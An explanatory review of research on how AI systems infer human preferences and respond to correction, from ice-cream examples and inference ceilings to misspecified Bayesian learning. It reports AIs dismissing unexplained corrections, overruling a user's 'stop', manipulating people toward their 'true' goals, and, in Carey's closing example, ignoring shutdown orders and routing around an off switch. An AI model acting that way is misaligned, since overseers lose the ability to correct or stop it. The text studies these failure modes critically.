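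According to research that Gershman reviews, most people believe that everyone has a "true self" which is good. They attribute good behaviour to the true self and bad behaviour to something more superficial, and they are reluctant to call someone's true self bad even when an experimenter tells them it is. Gershman suggests they may be inventing excuses for the behaviour, such as a recent bereavement, but notes that nobody has tested this directly. An AI that separates what you really want from what your biases make you say can reason the same way, treating the requests it expected as your real wishes and attributing the others to bias.

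An objection can even make the AI more confident in its original view. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one for each side, and both groups became more convinced of what they already thought. Gershman cites later work by Jern and colleagues showing that this can follow from Bayes' rule if readers suspect researchers of distorting their findings. The ice-cream AI would respond similarly if it thought chocolate lovers were even shyer about their taste than vanilla lovers. If it expects 20% of chocolate lovers and 30% of vanilla lovers to ask for chocolate, your request for chocolate raises its confidence that you prefer vanilla from 99% to 99.3%.

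### The inference ceiling

An AI can get stuck like this even if it doesn't believe humans have any bias. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a game in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks, which I will call tall and squat. Only the person knows which shape it should be. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one more, then the robot does. The tall shape needs one of the new blocks on top and the other at the side, in either order, while the squat shape needs both at the side.

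The robot infers your goal as most inverse reinforcement learning does, by assuming that you play as if you were working alone. If you want the squat shape, you have to put your block at the side. If you want the tall one, either position is equally good, so the robot expects you to choose the side half of the time. Let q be the probability it gave to the squat shape before you moved. After you put your block at the side, that becomes

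$$\frac{q}{q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)} = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because the robot's belief can't rise any further however rational it assumes you are. Suppose you want the squat shape and the robot starts with a 20% belief that you do (q = 20%). If you put your block at the side, its belief rises to 33%, and it puts its own block on top, which completes the tall shape. If you put your block on top, the robot puts its block at the side and still completes the tall shape. Whenever q is below one third, meaning the robot starts with more than two-thirds belief in the wrong shape, it will build that shape whichever move you make.

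Two thirds is 1/(1+b) with b = 1/2. The people who want the tall shape but start at the side affect the calculation in the same way as the embarrassed vanilla lovers, though they aren't making a mistake. The calculation depends only on how often someone with the other goal would do what you did.

Lazarski and Fisac also give a general version. If k moves are equally good for your goal, m moves are equally good for the other goal, and your move is in both sets, then b is k/m. With one good move for your goal and ten for the other, b is 1/10 and you can correct a robot that is up to 91% sure. If exactly the same moves suit both goals, b is 1 and the robot learns nothing from your move.

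The game leaves out most of what a real person would try. You can't shout or knock the tower over, and Lazarski and Fisac exclude moves such as putting a block far away from the others, because these would be extremely unlikely under either goal. They note that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. So you might be able to stop the robot with a move that makes no sense under either goal, even though both sensible moves fail.

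### Reading actions as deliberate signals

To fix this, Lazarski and Fisac have the robot assume that you choose your moves partly to show it what you want. The robot imagines you thinking about a simpler robot, one that reads your moves literally and occasionally makes a random mistake. If you want the tall shape, putting your block on top is slightly safer, because it leaves the simpler robot in no doubt. If you want the squat shape, you have to put the block at the side. A careful person would therefore use the top to mean "tall" and the side to mean "squat". Once the robot reads your moves this way, a block at the side convinces it that you want the squat shape, whatever it believed before.

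Lazarski and Fisac prove that their method gives the best possible result in games where each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. But a robot that starts out confident has to assume that people have very fine judgement. With the randomness they use in their plots, if the robot starts out 80% sure that the person wants the tall shape, someone who does want it expects to score 0.44 points more, out of a possible 2, by choosing the top rather than the side. If the robot starts out 99% sure, the difference is only 0.017 points. A block at the side can outweigh that 99% only if the robot assumes that people notice so small a difference and act on it about 99% of the time. Their method assumes perfectly rational people, who act on any difference, however small.

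Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already warned against this kind of assumption. For example, suppose 80% of people in the block game want the tall shape and the robot knows this. A literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it satisfies 80% of people. A robot that reads moves as signals satisfies everyone if everyone is signalling. But if people build without signalling, half of those who want the tall shape start at the side and get the squat one, so the robot satisfies only 60%.

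Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where human and robot share a payoff, a robot that expects teaching from a person who isn't teaching never does better than a literal robot with a person who is. The proof takes two steps. With a literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because Milli and Dragan define teaching as an improvement on ordinary behaviour. With a person who isn't teaching, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because the literal robot is the best response to such a person.

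They also tested the idea on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. In that experiment, 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the person two points, and a robot had to work out which from the person's route. Some participants played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would study their route and earn them a bonus. The robot that expected teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

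Part of the explanation is that not everyone who tries to teach does it the way the model predicts. The teaching model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot using the teaching model fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly fell. They point out that this drop is too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

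A better model of people doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Milli and Dragan give an example with nine observations, three from people with one goal and six from people with another. The robot assumes the two goals are equally likely. A third of each group does the same ambiguous thing. A robot that knows this rate gives the two goals even odds when it sees the ambiguous behaviour. A robot that wrongly thinks the behaviour is twice as common in the larger group favours that group's goal, and does better overall because this error offsets its mistaken prior.

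Lazarski and Fisac reply that even if the signalling model is inaccurate, it makes a robot more responsive and so gives people more control over what happens. This is a fair answer about correction, because somebody who wants the squat shape can never get it from a literal robot that starts out 80% sure of the tall one, while anyone who learns how the signalling robot interprets moves can get either shape every time. But people who haven't learned this are worse off, and a household robot will meet many of them.

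An AI has more reason to treat words like "stop" as signals than to treat the position of a block as one, because people normally say such words in order to be understood. But for the ice-cream AI, treating your words this way would mean giving up the bias model. If it assumes that you choose your words to get the ice cream you like best, it can't allow for a vanilla lover who asks for chocolate. It would correctly give you chocolate, but it would also give chocolate to people who want vanilla and are too embarrassed to say so.

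### Robots that estimate how rational you are

So far the AI has had a fixed estimate of how often people act against their preferences. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm estimates this during the interaction, along with the preferences themselves. The arm carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to correct its path. If a preference the robot knows about explains the push, the robot concludes that the person is acting purposefully and learns from it. If none does, it concludes that, as far as it can tell, the push was close to random.

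The method was meant to catch one kind of misspecification, where the person cares about something missing from the robot's list. In one test, 12 people guided the robot's arm to keep the cup away from their bodies. The robot knew about efficient movement and distances to the table and the laptop, but not about distance to people. It correctly ended up with little confidence in any explanation.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask about a correction it can't explain. But if the robot is carrying out a task while a person occasionally intervenes, they say it may be appropriate to "simply dismiss human corrections that it cannot explain" and continue. A robot that plans by averaging over its beliefs will do much the same without a special rule. If it thinks a correction was completely random, the correction doesn't change its beliefs, so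 it goes back to its old plan.

There was good reason for the robot to ignore some pushes. In a study with 12 other participants, a robot with a fixed estimate of human rationality misinterpreted corrections about things it couldn't represent. For example, it could take pushes meant to keep the cup upright as instructions about the cup's height above the table. The robot that estimated rationality made significantly fewer such errors, and did no worse when it could represent the correction. Ignoring a push kept it from learning something false, but didn't put the cup upright. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with this robot, but didn't rate it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted.

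If you are trying to stop a robot with a push it can't explain, whether it asks you about the push or dismisses it matters far more than the estimate itself. If it asks, you have at least interrupted it. If it dismisses the push, you are in the same position as the person asking for chocolate, except that the robot thinks you are erratic rather than embarrassed.

Estimating rationality can also make objections less effective when the robot's list of possible preferences includes the true one. Suppose the ice-cream AI is again 99% sure of vanilla, but now thinks that 90% of people are careful and name their favourite flavour 95% of the time, while the other 10% are careless and name either flavour at random. After you ask for chocolate twice, it is still 76% sure of vanilla, largely because its probability that you are careless has risen from 10% to 71%. An AI that assumed everyone had the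 average error rate would be only 52% sure. The AI that estimates your rationality starts to favour chocolate after your fourth request, because a careless person would probably have said "vanilla" by then.

According to Bobu and colleagues, a more basic limitation is that a robot may find a wrong explanation that fits. In another test, people started from a different position, and some who were keeping the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot confidently concluded that the person cared about the laptop. The more preferences a robot can consider, the more often this will happen, and only varied evidence can expose the mistake. Their method also can't distinguish a fault in its list of preferences from a fault in its model of how people behave.

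### Evidence that the bias does not predict

To change the ice-cream AI's mind, you need to do something that a chocolate lover would do and an embarrassed vanilla lover probably wouldn't. Suppose the AI sees you choose chocolate when you believe nobody is watching. An embarrassed vanilla lover would have no one to impress, so the AI thinks they would take chocolate only 2% of the time, while a chocolate lover always would. Your request left the odds on vanilla at 29.7 to 1, and this choice cuts them to 29.7 × 0.02, or about 0.6 to 1. The AI's confidence in vanilla drops from 96.7% to 37%, a change that a hundred requests could not produce.

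Gershman concludes that directly attacking a person's central belief is relatively ineffective, and that persuaders should weaken the side assumptions that protect it. He describes an experiment in which people chose between two gold mines after learning that someone would secretly tamper with some of the results. They learned more from finding rocks when the tamperer could only add gold, and so couldn't have caused the rocks, than when the tamperer could only swap gold for rocks.

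Suppose the AI thinks 30% of people are embarrassed by plain tastes in general, and that these people admit to one on 5% of occasions, compared with 50% for everyone else. After asking for chocolate, you mention that your favourite dinner is plain buttered pasta. The AI's confidence in vanilla falls from 96.7% to 80%. If you later admit to liking plain toast as well, it falls to 30%, even though you've said nothing more about ice cream. These admissions wouldn't lower its confidence if it thought your embarrassment applied only to vanilla.

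Both methods work only if you know which bias the AI suspects, and both take time. You can wait for another chance to choose ice cream in private, but if a robot has started sawing and attributes your shouting to panic, you may not have time to show it that you are generally calm.

### The cost of another excuse

The AI could also explain away the private choice by supposing that some vanilla lovers are so embarrassed that they keep up the pretence even when alone. If it assumes from the start that this is true of 1% of vanilla lovers, your private choice leaves it 61% sure that you prefer vanilla, compared with 37% without this assumption. If it assumes 5%, it stays 84% sure. Assuming only about 0.4% is enough to keep it above 50%.

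But an AI that follows Bayes' rule has to assign this probability before it sees the evidence. It can't wait until you have chosen chocolate in private and then give the excuse whatever probability would let it keep believing you want vanilla. Gershman likewise argues that when people keep inventing side assumptions, a new one helps only if it was reasonably probable to begin with. Conspiracy theories often need one shaky assumption to support another, and each addition makes the whole theory less probable.

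Suppose the AI starts out 99% sure that you prefer vanilla to chocolate, and that 30% of vanilla lovers pretend to prefer chocolate in company, a tenth of those also pretend when alone, and a tenth of those would pay double for chocolate to keep up the pretense. Ignoring occasional slips, the AI is 96.7% sure you prefer vanilla after you ask for chocolate in company, 75% sure after you choose it alone, and 23% sure after you pay double for it. An initial 1% chance that you prefer chocolate is eventually enough to make it the more likely preference, because a chocolate lover would make all three choices and few vanilla lovers would.

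The AI could instead use a vaguer excuse and suppose that every vanilla lover picks one of ten flavours at random each time. Because this theory makes every flavour equally likely, it gives your request for chocolate only a one-in-ten chance. Two such requests lower the AI's confidence that you love vanilla to just under 50%, and a third lowers it to 9%. An excuse that predicted exactly what you asked for would fit your requests better, but it would usually have to start with a low probability.

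The exception is an excuse that predicts exactly what you did and was fairly probable to begin with. If the AI assumes that 2% of vanilla lovers would act like chocolate lovers in every situation, public or private, it will remain at least 66% sure that you prefer vanilla, whatever you say or do. Behaving like a chocolate lover can't show the AI that you aren't one of that 2%, because it expects the same behaviour from both groups.

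## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

The vanilla lover who always acts like a chocolate lover is one case of a more general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem arises for any behaviour. Even an AI that knew what a person would do in every possible situation, including how they would answer any question, couldn't work out from that alone what the person wants.

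Their argument splits a person into two parts. A reward function R is like a utility function, but scores actions instead of outcomes. A planner p turns those scores into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. If π is the complete list of what the person does, then a pair (p, R) explains the person if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The AI knows π and wants to know R. Suppose you always take chocolate when you can choose between chocolate and vanilla. At least three pairs explain this:

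| You are | What you want | How you choose | What a helpful AI brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Chocolate | You take what you like best | Chocolate |
| Anti-rational | Vanilla | You take what you like least | Vanilla |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | You follow the rule "take chocolate" | Either |

All three explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so watching you for longer can't show which is right. Telling the AI that you love chocolate doesn't help either. An anti-rational vanilla lover would say that too, because it gets them the wrong ice cream.

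The same construction works for behaviour of any complexity. A person looks perfectly rational if the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else. They look anti-rational if the signs of those rewards are reversed and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

An AI that knows nothing about the planner can therefore do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half of the largest possible loss. Say the right flavour is worth +1 to you and the wrong one −1. An AI that always brings the wrong flavour falls 2 points short of the best result. One that tosses a coin falls 1 point short on average, and no other strategy has a better worst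 case.

Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully reveal a person's rewards. For example, doubling every reward makes no difference to what a rational person does. That ambiguity is harmless, and watching a rational person in enough different environments can resolve the rest. But if the person may be irrational, new observations don't settle what they want, because the AI can always change its account of their mistakes to fit what it observes.

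### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule out absurd-sounding explanations like the anti-rational vanilla lover by preferring simpler ones, as scientists usually do. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a pair explains your behaviour, running its planner on its reward function produces π, so the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π alone. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of π plus a few extra instructions, such as "ignore the rewards and do this", so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

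The true explanation of a person's behaviour also has an opposite that is almost as simple. If you reverse the sign of every reward and the planner reverses it back, the behaviour stays the same. An AI that prefers simple explanations therefore has almost no reason to choose what you want over the exact opposite.

The true explanation is also likely to be longer than the three in the table, because it has to specify your biases exactly. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's preferences would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of product. Suppose this and similar details take 100 bits, and the AI halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit. The odds against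 the true explanation start at about 10³⁰ to 1, and they never improve, because the rival explanations predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three pairs are close to the minimum length, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is much longer, and support this with evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people and even within one person. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

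### What the AI has to assume

To rule out the wrong explanations, the AI needs an assumption about the person's wants or mistakes that it can't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), Gorman and Armstrong give examples such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be too long to write by hand.

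People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. By the same argument, they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, such as "people who shout 'stop' usually want you to stop" or "people who ask for chocolate may be embarrassed about vanilla". The result therefore doesn't rule out knowing what someone wants, but it does show that an AI needs some of the same assumptions and can't get them from more data.

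Looking inside a person's brain might help separate their preferences from their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. Only one possible hand can beat hers, but Bob is playing as if he has it. Alice stays in. She may want to win the money and be judging her chances by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging her chances by his confident manner. These opposite goals lead to the same choice. If you could see her brain calculating the odds from the cards, you would conclude that she wanted the money. But you would first have to know which part of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

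The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, the AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

Christiano argues that if an AI only has to do a task as well as an expert, it can copy the expert, and a more accurate model of the expert's behaviour makes a better copy. But to do better than the expert, it has to know which parts of that behaviour are mistakes. Even a perfect prediction of the expert's behaviour includes the mistakes without identifying them. This is why he says the model of human error "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

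A model of people's errors is hard to train by the usual methods, which reward accurate predictions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn people's biases from data. Christiano thinks a simple model of errors is about right for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational, but he doesn't expect this to carry over to running a company or designing a city.

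### How accurate the model of human error has to be

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine whether an AI will be nearly right about what people want if its designers give it a nearly right model of human error. They prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

The discouraging result covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. However small an error you allow in the AI's model of the person, there is a possible person for whom the inferred reward has more than half the largest possible squared error. This is true even when the AI sees only the actions that person is most likely to take. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but is unusually drawn to the precise actions that the AI observed. Hong and colleagues think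 such people are unlikely to exist.

The encouraging result says that under certain conditions

$$E\big[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

θ* is the set of numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̃ is the AI's estimate of them. D is the average difference between the person's real behaviour and the AI's model of it, and c is a positive constant. Halving D therefore halves the upper bound on the squared error in the AI's estimate of the reward.

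The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly requires that if a choice becomes less likely as a reward rises, it doesn't become more likely again as the reward rises further. For example, making chocolate more rewarding to someone who already prefers it should never make them choose vanilla. Embarrassment could break this rule if someone who mildly likes vanilla asks for it, but someone who adores it is too embarrassed and asks for chocolate.

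Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with 10 people who played a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The AI had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The AI's estimates steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the players from a near-perfect pilot to an imitation of how they actually flew, and small errors in the model never caused very large errors in the estimates. This is good evidence for that game, but the AI had to infer only one number. An AI that has to infer everything a person cares about can be wrong in many more ways.

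In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate examine when an AI with the wrong model of human error is still guaranteed to learn a reward function that recommends the right behaviour. If the AI assumes people are perfectly rational, any error in its model removes the guarantee. If it assumes they are noisily rational, it can be wrong about the pattern of their mistakes, provided they choose the best action more often than any other. But neither assumption gives a guarantee if the AI is wrong about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to.

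That paper counted a reward function as either right or wrong, without distinguishing small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all behaviour identically, to 1, where they rank it in opposite order. They prove that if the AI is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or the effects of actions, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

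A small mistake can matter this much because the reasons for and against a choice may be large and nearly equal. Suppose going to the dentist today costs you 100 points of pain and is worth 101 points to you tomorrow. You are impatient and count tomorrow at only 90% of its value, so the benefit feels like 90.9 points and you tell the AI to cancel. Say the AI knows about the pain and can tell from your reluctance that the benefit feels like 90.9. If it knows you count tomorrow at 90%, it calculates that the benefit is really 90.9/0.90 = 101, concludes that you are procrastinating, and treats your objection as a mistake. If it thinks you count tomorrow at 91%, it gets 90.9/0.91 = 99.9 and concludes that you are right to cancel.

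Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the plain distance between two sets of numbers, because two reward functions with very small numbers then count as close even if one is the exact opposite of the other. They also object that the encouraging result assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. These are fair criticisms of the theorem, but they don't invalidate the results from the landing game. Skalse and Abate's own theorems concern what can be guaranteed, and provide little information about how often the bad cases occur. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid those cases, as long as this doesn't rule out the true one.

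Simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) suggest that an AI can make serious errors about what a person wants even when the person's biases are ordinary. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. An AI that assumes they are noisily rational concludes that they value the small reward nearly as much as the large one. Across the tests, the wrong model of human error did far more damage than the irrationality itself. Skalse and Abate note that the damage shrank as the model improved, which supports Hong and colleagues' view that better models are worth building.

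*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that under a standard model of noisy behaviour, some reward function will fit the behaviour of anyone who takes every action at least occasionally. If the model is wrong, the AI still infers a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's real one. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the AI has understood the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) removes one source of error by dropping earlier work's common assumption that the way people choose stays fixed while the AI learns from them.

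### Who decides that an objection is a mistake

An AI that took every word literally would often serve people badly. Gorman and Armstrong note that people often don't state what they really want. People also give in to temptation. Suppose you are giving up smoking and tell your AI assistant never to order you cigarettes, but late one night you tell it to order some. It can't follow both instructions, and the rule "do what the person says" doesn't determine which one it should follow. Always following the latest instruction would mean assuming that it reflects what you really want, which would be wrong for many people trying to quit.

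Trusting what people do over what they say isn't reliable either. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends videos, some of which hold viewers' attention with tricks such as cliff-hangers. A system that knew each viewer's tastes and weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the videos they would like best got them to finish only about 46%, but left them better off. If one of those viewers said "stop showing me these" and kept watching, their words would be better evidence than their behaviour.

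So an AI should sometimes discount an objection, but an AI that is free to act on this reasoning may go much further. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can either leave a person alone or change how the person behaves, whether by propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. If the person is at all irrational, leaving them alone scores worse than turning them into someone who pursues their own goals perfectly. An AI that only maximises the person's reward will therefore take control of them, even if it has understood their goals correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework cannot yet represent self-determination.

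Similarly, after experiments showed that people's choices depend on things that shouldn't matter, some economists tried to work out what people would choose if they made no errors, and treated that as what they really want. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has shown such an agent exists. If you take cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front, and fruit when the fruit is, you may have made no error of reasoning either time. You may just want cake more when it is in front of you, so removing your errors would not reveal which one you "really" prefer.

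If they are right, the AI's problem is worse than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because sometimes there is no true R to find. Christiano raises the same possibility when he suggests that we may learn from cognitive science that our question wasn't well defined. People can still be mistaken. If you reach for a glass of bleach because you think it is water, you are wrong about what is in the glass, and you would agree as soon as someone told you. An AI that stops you relies on a fact you can check, while an AI that overrules your choice of cake relies on a theory about which of your wishes is the real one.

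The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned about such theories in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He argued that once people believe everyone has a "real" self that wants what is rational, they can ignore what actual people say and coerce them in the name of their real selves. Berlin accepted that it is sometimes right to coerce people for their own good, but he rejected the further claim that this isn't coercion because they secretly wanted it.

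An AI in an assistance game risks making this claim. If it decides that your "stop" was a mistake, it treats carrying on as doing what you want. Its calculation includes no penalty for overruling you unless the designers have included your wish not to be overruled among the things you might care about. Even then, the AI has to estimate how strong that wish is, and it could get that wrong too.

Berlin's warning leaves room for the AI to refuse to order the cigarettes, but it shows that the AI needs some authority for refusing besides its own theory of what you really want. Here it has your earlier instruction, which you gave knowing you would be tempted, and it can tell you openly that it is refusing because you asked it to. The ice-cream AI has only an assumption about embarrassed vanilla lovers, which its designers may have chosen and you never agreed to.

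## Why more evidence may not remove false certainty

When two explanations predict the same behaviour, watching somebody for longer doesn't help an AI choose between them. If none of the hypotheses the AI considers is true, more evidence can even make it almost certain of a false one.

Suppose you like variety in your ice cream. You pick vanilla about 60% of the time and chocolate the rest, and over 20 evenings you pick vanilla 12 times. The AI considers only two hypotheses, "90% vanilla" and "90% chocolate", and starts by giving each a probability of one half. Each vanilla you pick multiplies the odds on "90% vanilla" by nine, and each chocolate divides them by nine. The eight chocolates cancel eight of the vanillas, which leaves four:

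$$\frac{0.9^{12} \times 0.1^{8}}{0.1^{12} \times 0.9^{8}} = 9^4 = 6{,}561$$

The AI is now 99.98% sure that you pick vanilla 90% of the time, which you don't. That hypothesis fits the evidence badly, because someone who picked vanilla 90% of the time would pick it 12 times or fewer in only about one in 2,400 runs of 20 evenings. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so one that fits badly can still end up the most probable if the alternative fits worse. If the AI had given "60% vanilla" a chance of just 1% at the start, it would now be 91% sure of that instead.

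### The least bad hypothesis

The statistician Robert Berk worked out in general where such beliefs end up. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior eventually confines itself to a particular set of hypotheses. If the truth is available, the set contains only the truth. If it isn't, the set contains the least bad of the hypotheses on offer. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, gives the measure of badness, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

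$$D = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

P(x) is how often you really choose x, and Q(x) is how often you would choose it if the hypothesis were true. D is zero if the two match exactly and grows as the predictions get worse. For your ice-cream habit, D is 0.31 for "90% vanilla" and 0.75 for "90% chocolate". On average, each choice raises the logarithm of the odds on "90% vanilla" by the difference, 0.44, which multiplies the odds by about 1.55. If you keep the same habit for 200 evenings, the odds reach 9⁴⁰, a 39-digit number.

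Adding more hypotheses doesn't solve this problem if the truth is still not among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a version of the result for very large families of hypotheses in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. The posterior still concentrates around the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth.

This AI also gets harder to correct the longer it observes you. Each request for chocolate divides the odds on vanilla by nine. After 20 evenings, four chocolate requests in a row would make the AI undecided, but after 200 evenings it would take 40. If you kept asking for chocolate, the AI would only become sure that you choose chocolate 90% of the time. Telling it that you like variety would change nothing, because both of its hypotheses make that remark equally likely.

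The AI can become just as certain when its hypotheses are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a learner who thinks a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. If the coin is actually fair, the learner may well become strongly convinced of one or the other. The same happens with ice cream if you pick each flavour half of the time. After 20 evenings, there is an 18% chance that you have picked each flavour ten times, which leaves the AI undecided. Otherwise, one flavour is ahead by at least two, and the AI is at least 98.8% sure. After 2,000 evenings, the chance of an exact tie is under 2%, so the AI will almost certainly be at least 98.8% sure of one flavour. Which flavour it favours depends on chance and can change later. Berk had already given an example in which the posterior never converges.

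This happens with real data too. Biologists who use Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees from genetic sequences had long noticed that the methods gave some trees suspiciously high probabilities. Yang and Zhu (2018) found in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* that when the competing models are nearly equally wrong, these methods tend to favor one with high confidence and reject the rest.

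An AI's actions affect what evidence it gets. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to this case, and finds that the learner's beliefs concentrate on whichever models fit best given how often it takes each action. Suppose you pick vanilla 80% of the time at lunch but only 30% of the time after dinner, and the AI doesn't consider that the time of day might matter. It will become sure that you love vanilla if it mostly offers you ice cream at lunch, and equally sure that you love chocolate if it mostly offers it after dinner.

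Russell thinks the least bad hypothesis may do very little harm. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports an exchange in which he supposes that the AI's prior rules out a person's true utility function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1%. An AI that maximised this substitute would get the person at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than people could achieve unaided.

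Berk's result implies that the AI settles on the hypothesis that best predicts what you do, which may not be the one that serves you best. Suppose one hypothesis gets your everyday tastes slightly wrong but includes your nut allergy. A rival leaves out the allergy but is 1% better at predicting each everyday choice. One choice in a thousand involves nuts, and the first hypothesis is 100 times better at predicting that one. After a thousand choices, the everyday ones have raised the odds on the rival by a factor of about 20,000 and the nut choice has cut them by a factor of 100, so the AI favours the rival by about 200 to 1. It will serve you very well until it gives you food containing nuts.

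### An error outside everything the AI doubts

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a game in which an AI's uncertainty about what a person wants is reasonable, but a part of its program that it assumes is correct contains a mistake.

The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is a fact about your preferences that only you know. It is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. You recommend an action before the AI acts. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong and gave the AI the formula 2 + 52θ for the risky action. The AI assigns the right probabilities to θ but doesn't know that its formula could be wrong.

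The faulty formula values the risky action at either 2 or 54, depending on θ. Both are better than 1, so the AI takes the risky action whatever θ is. It assumes that people recommend the best action in more than 99% of cases and otherwise pick one at random. If you recommend the safe action, it can only interpret this as a random pick, so it learns nothing from it. Even proving to the AI that θ is 1 would only strengthen its preference for the risky action, because it would then expect a value of 54.

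The formula is faulty and θ is 1 in 10% × 50% = 5% of cases. Each of these costs you 50, which takes 2.5 off the average value of the game. You can never get more than 2 in the other 95% of cases, so the total is at most

$$0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 50 = -0.6$$

No instructions you could give would raise the average above zero. You would do better not to use the AI at all.

Adding an off switch does not improve the game's outcome. Carey lets you tell the AI to shut down after it has started the risky action. Shutting down is worth 0, but the AI still decides whether to obey, and the faulty one carries on because it expects that to be worth 2 or 54.

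The off-switch game theorems don't rule this out, because they apply only when the AI's beliefs about your preferences follow correctly from the evidence. If the AI uses a wrong formula, it misinterprets your orders, and further orders won't bring its beliefs closer to the truth. Carey notes that the example would need hardly any change to show a wrong prior causing the same problem.

In the next version of the game, the programmers hard-code the AI to shut down whenever you tell it to. You can recommend the safe action, then say "shut down" if the AI starts on the risky one. A working AI takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty AI ignores your recommendation but has to obey the shutdown order, which gives 0. The game's expected value is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, even though the faulty AI is still just as wrong about what you want.

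This works only if the AI has to pass through the state in which the switch works. If it can go round that state, the faulty AI will do so. It thinks you would only shut it down by accident, but even a small chance of an accident is worth avoiding when so much seems to be at stake. Carey tries to remove this incentive by paying the AI to shut down:

| AI's reward for shutting down | Effect of going round the switch | What the faulty AI does | Value of the game to you |
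|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prevents an accidental shutdown | Goes round it | Negative |
| A large fixed sum | Loses the reward | Shuts down, but so does a working AI | 0 |
| Whatever it expected from carrying on | Costs the AI a little | Shuts down when told | 0.9 |
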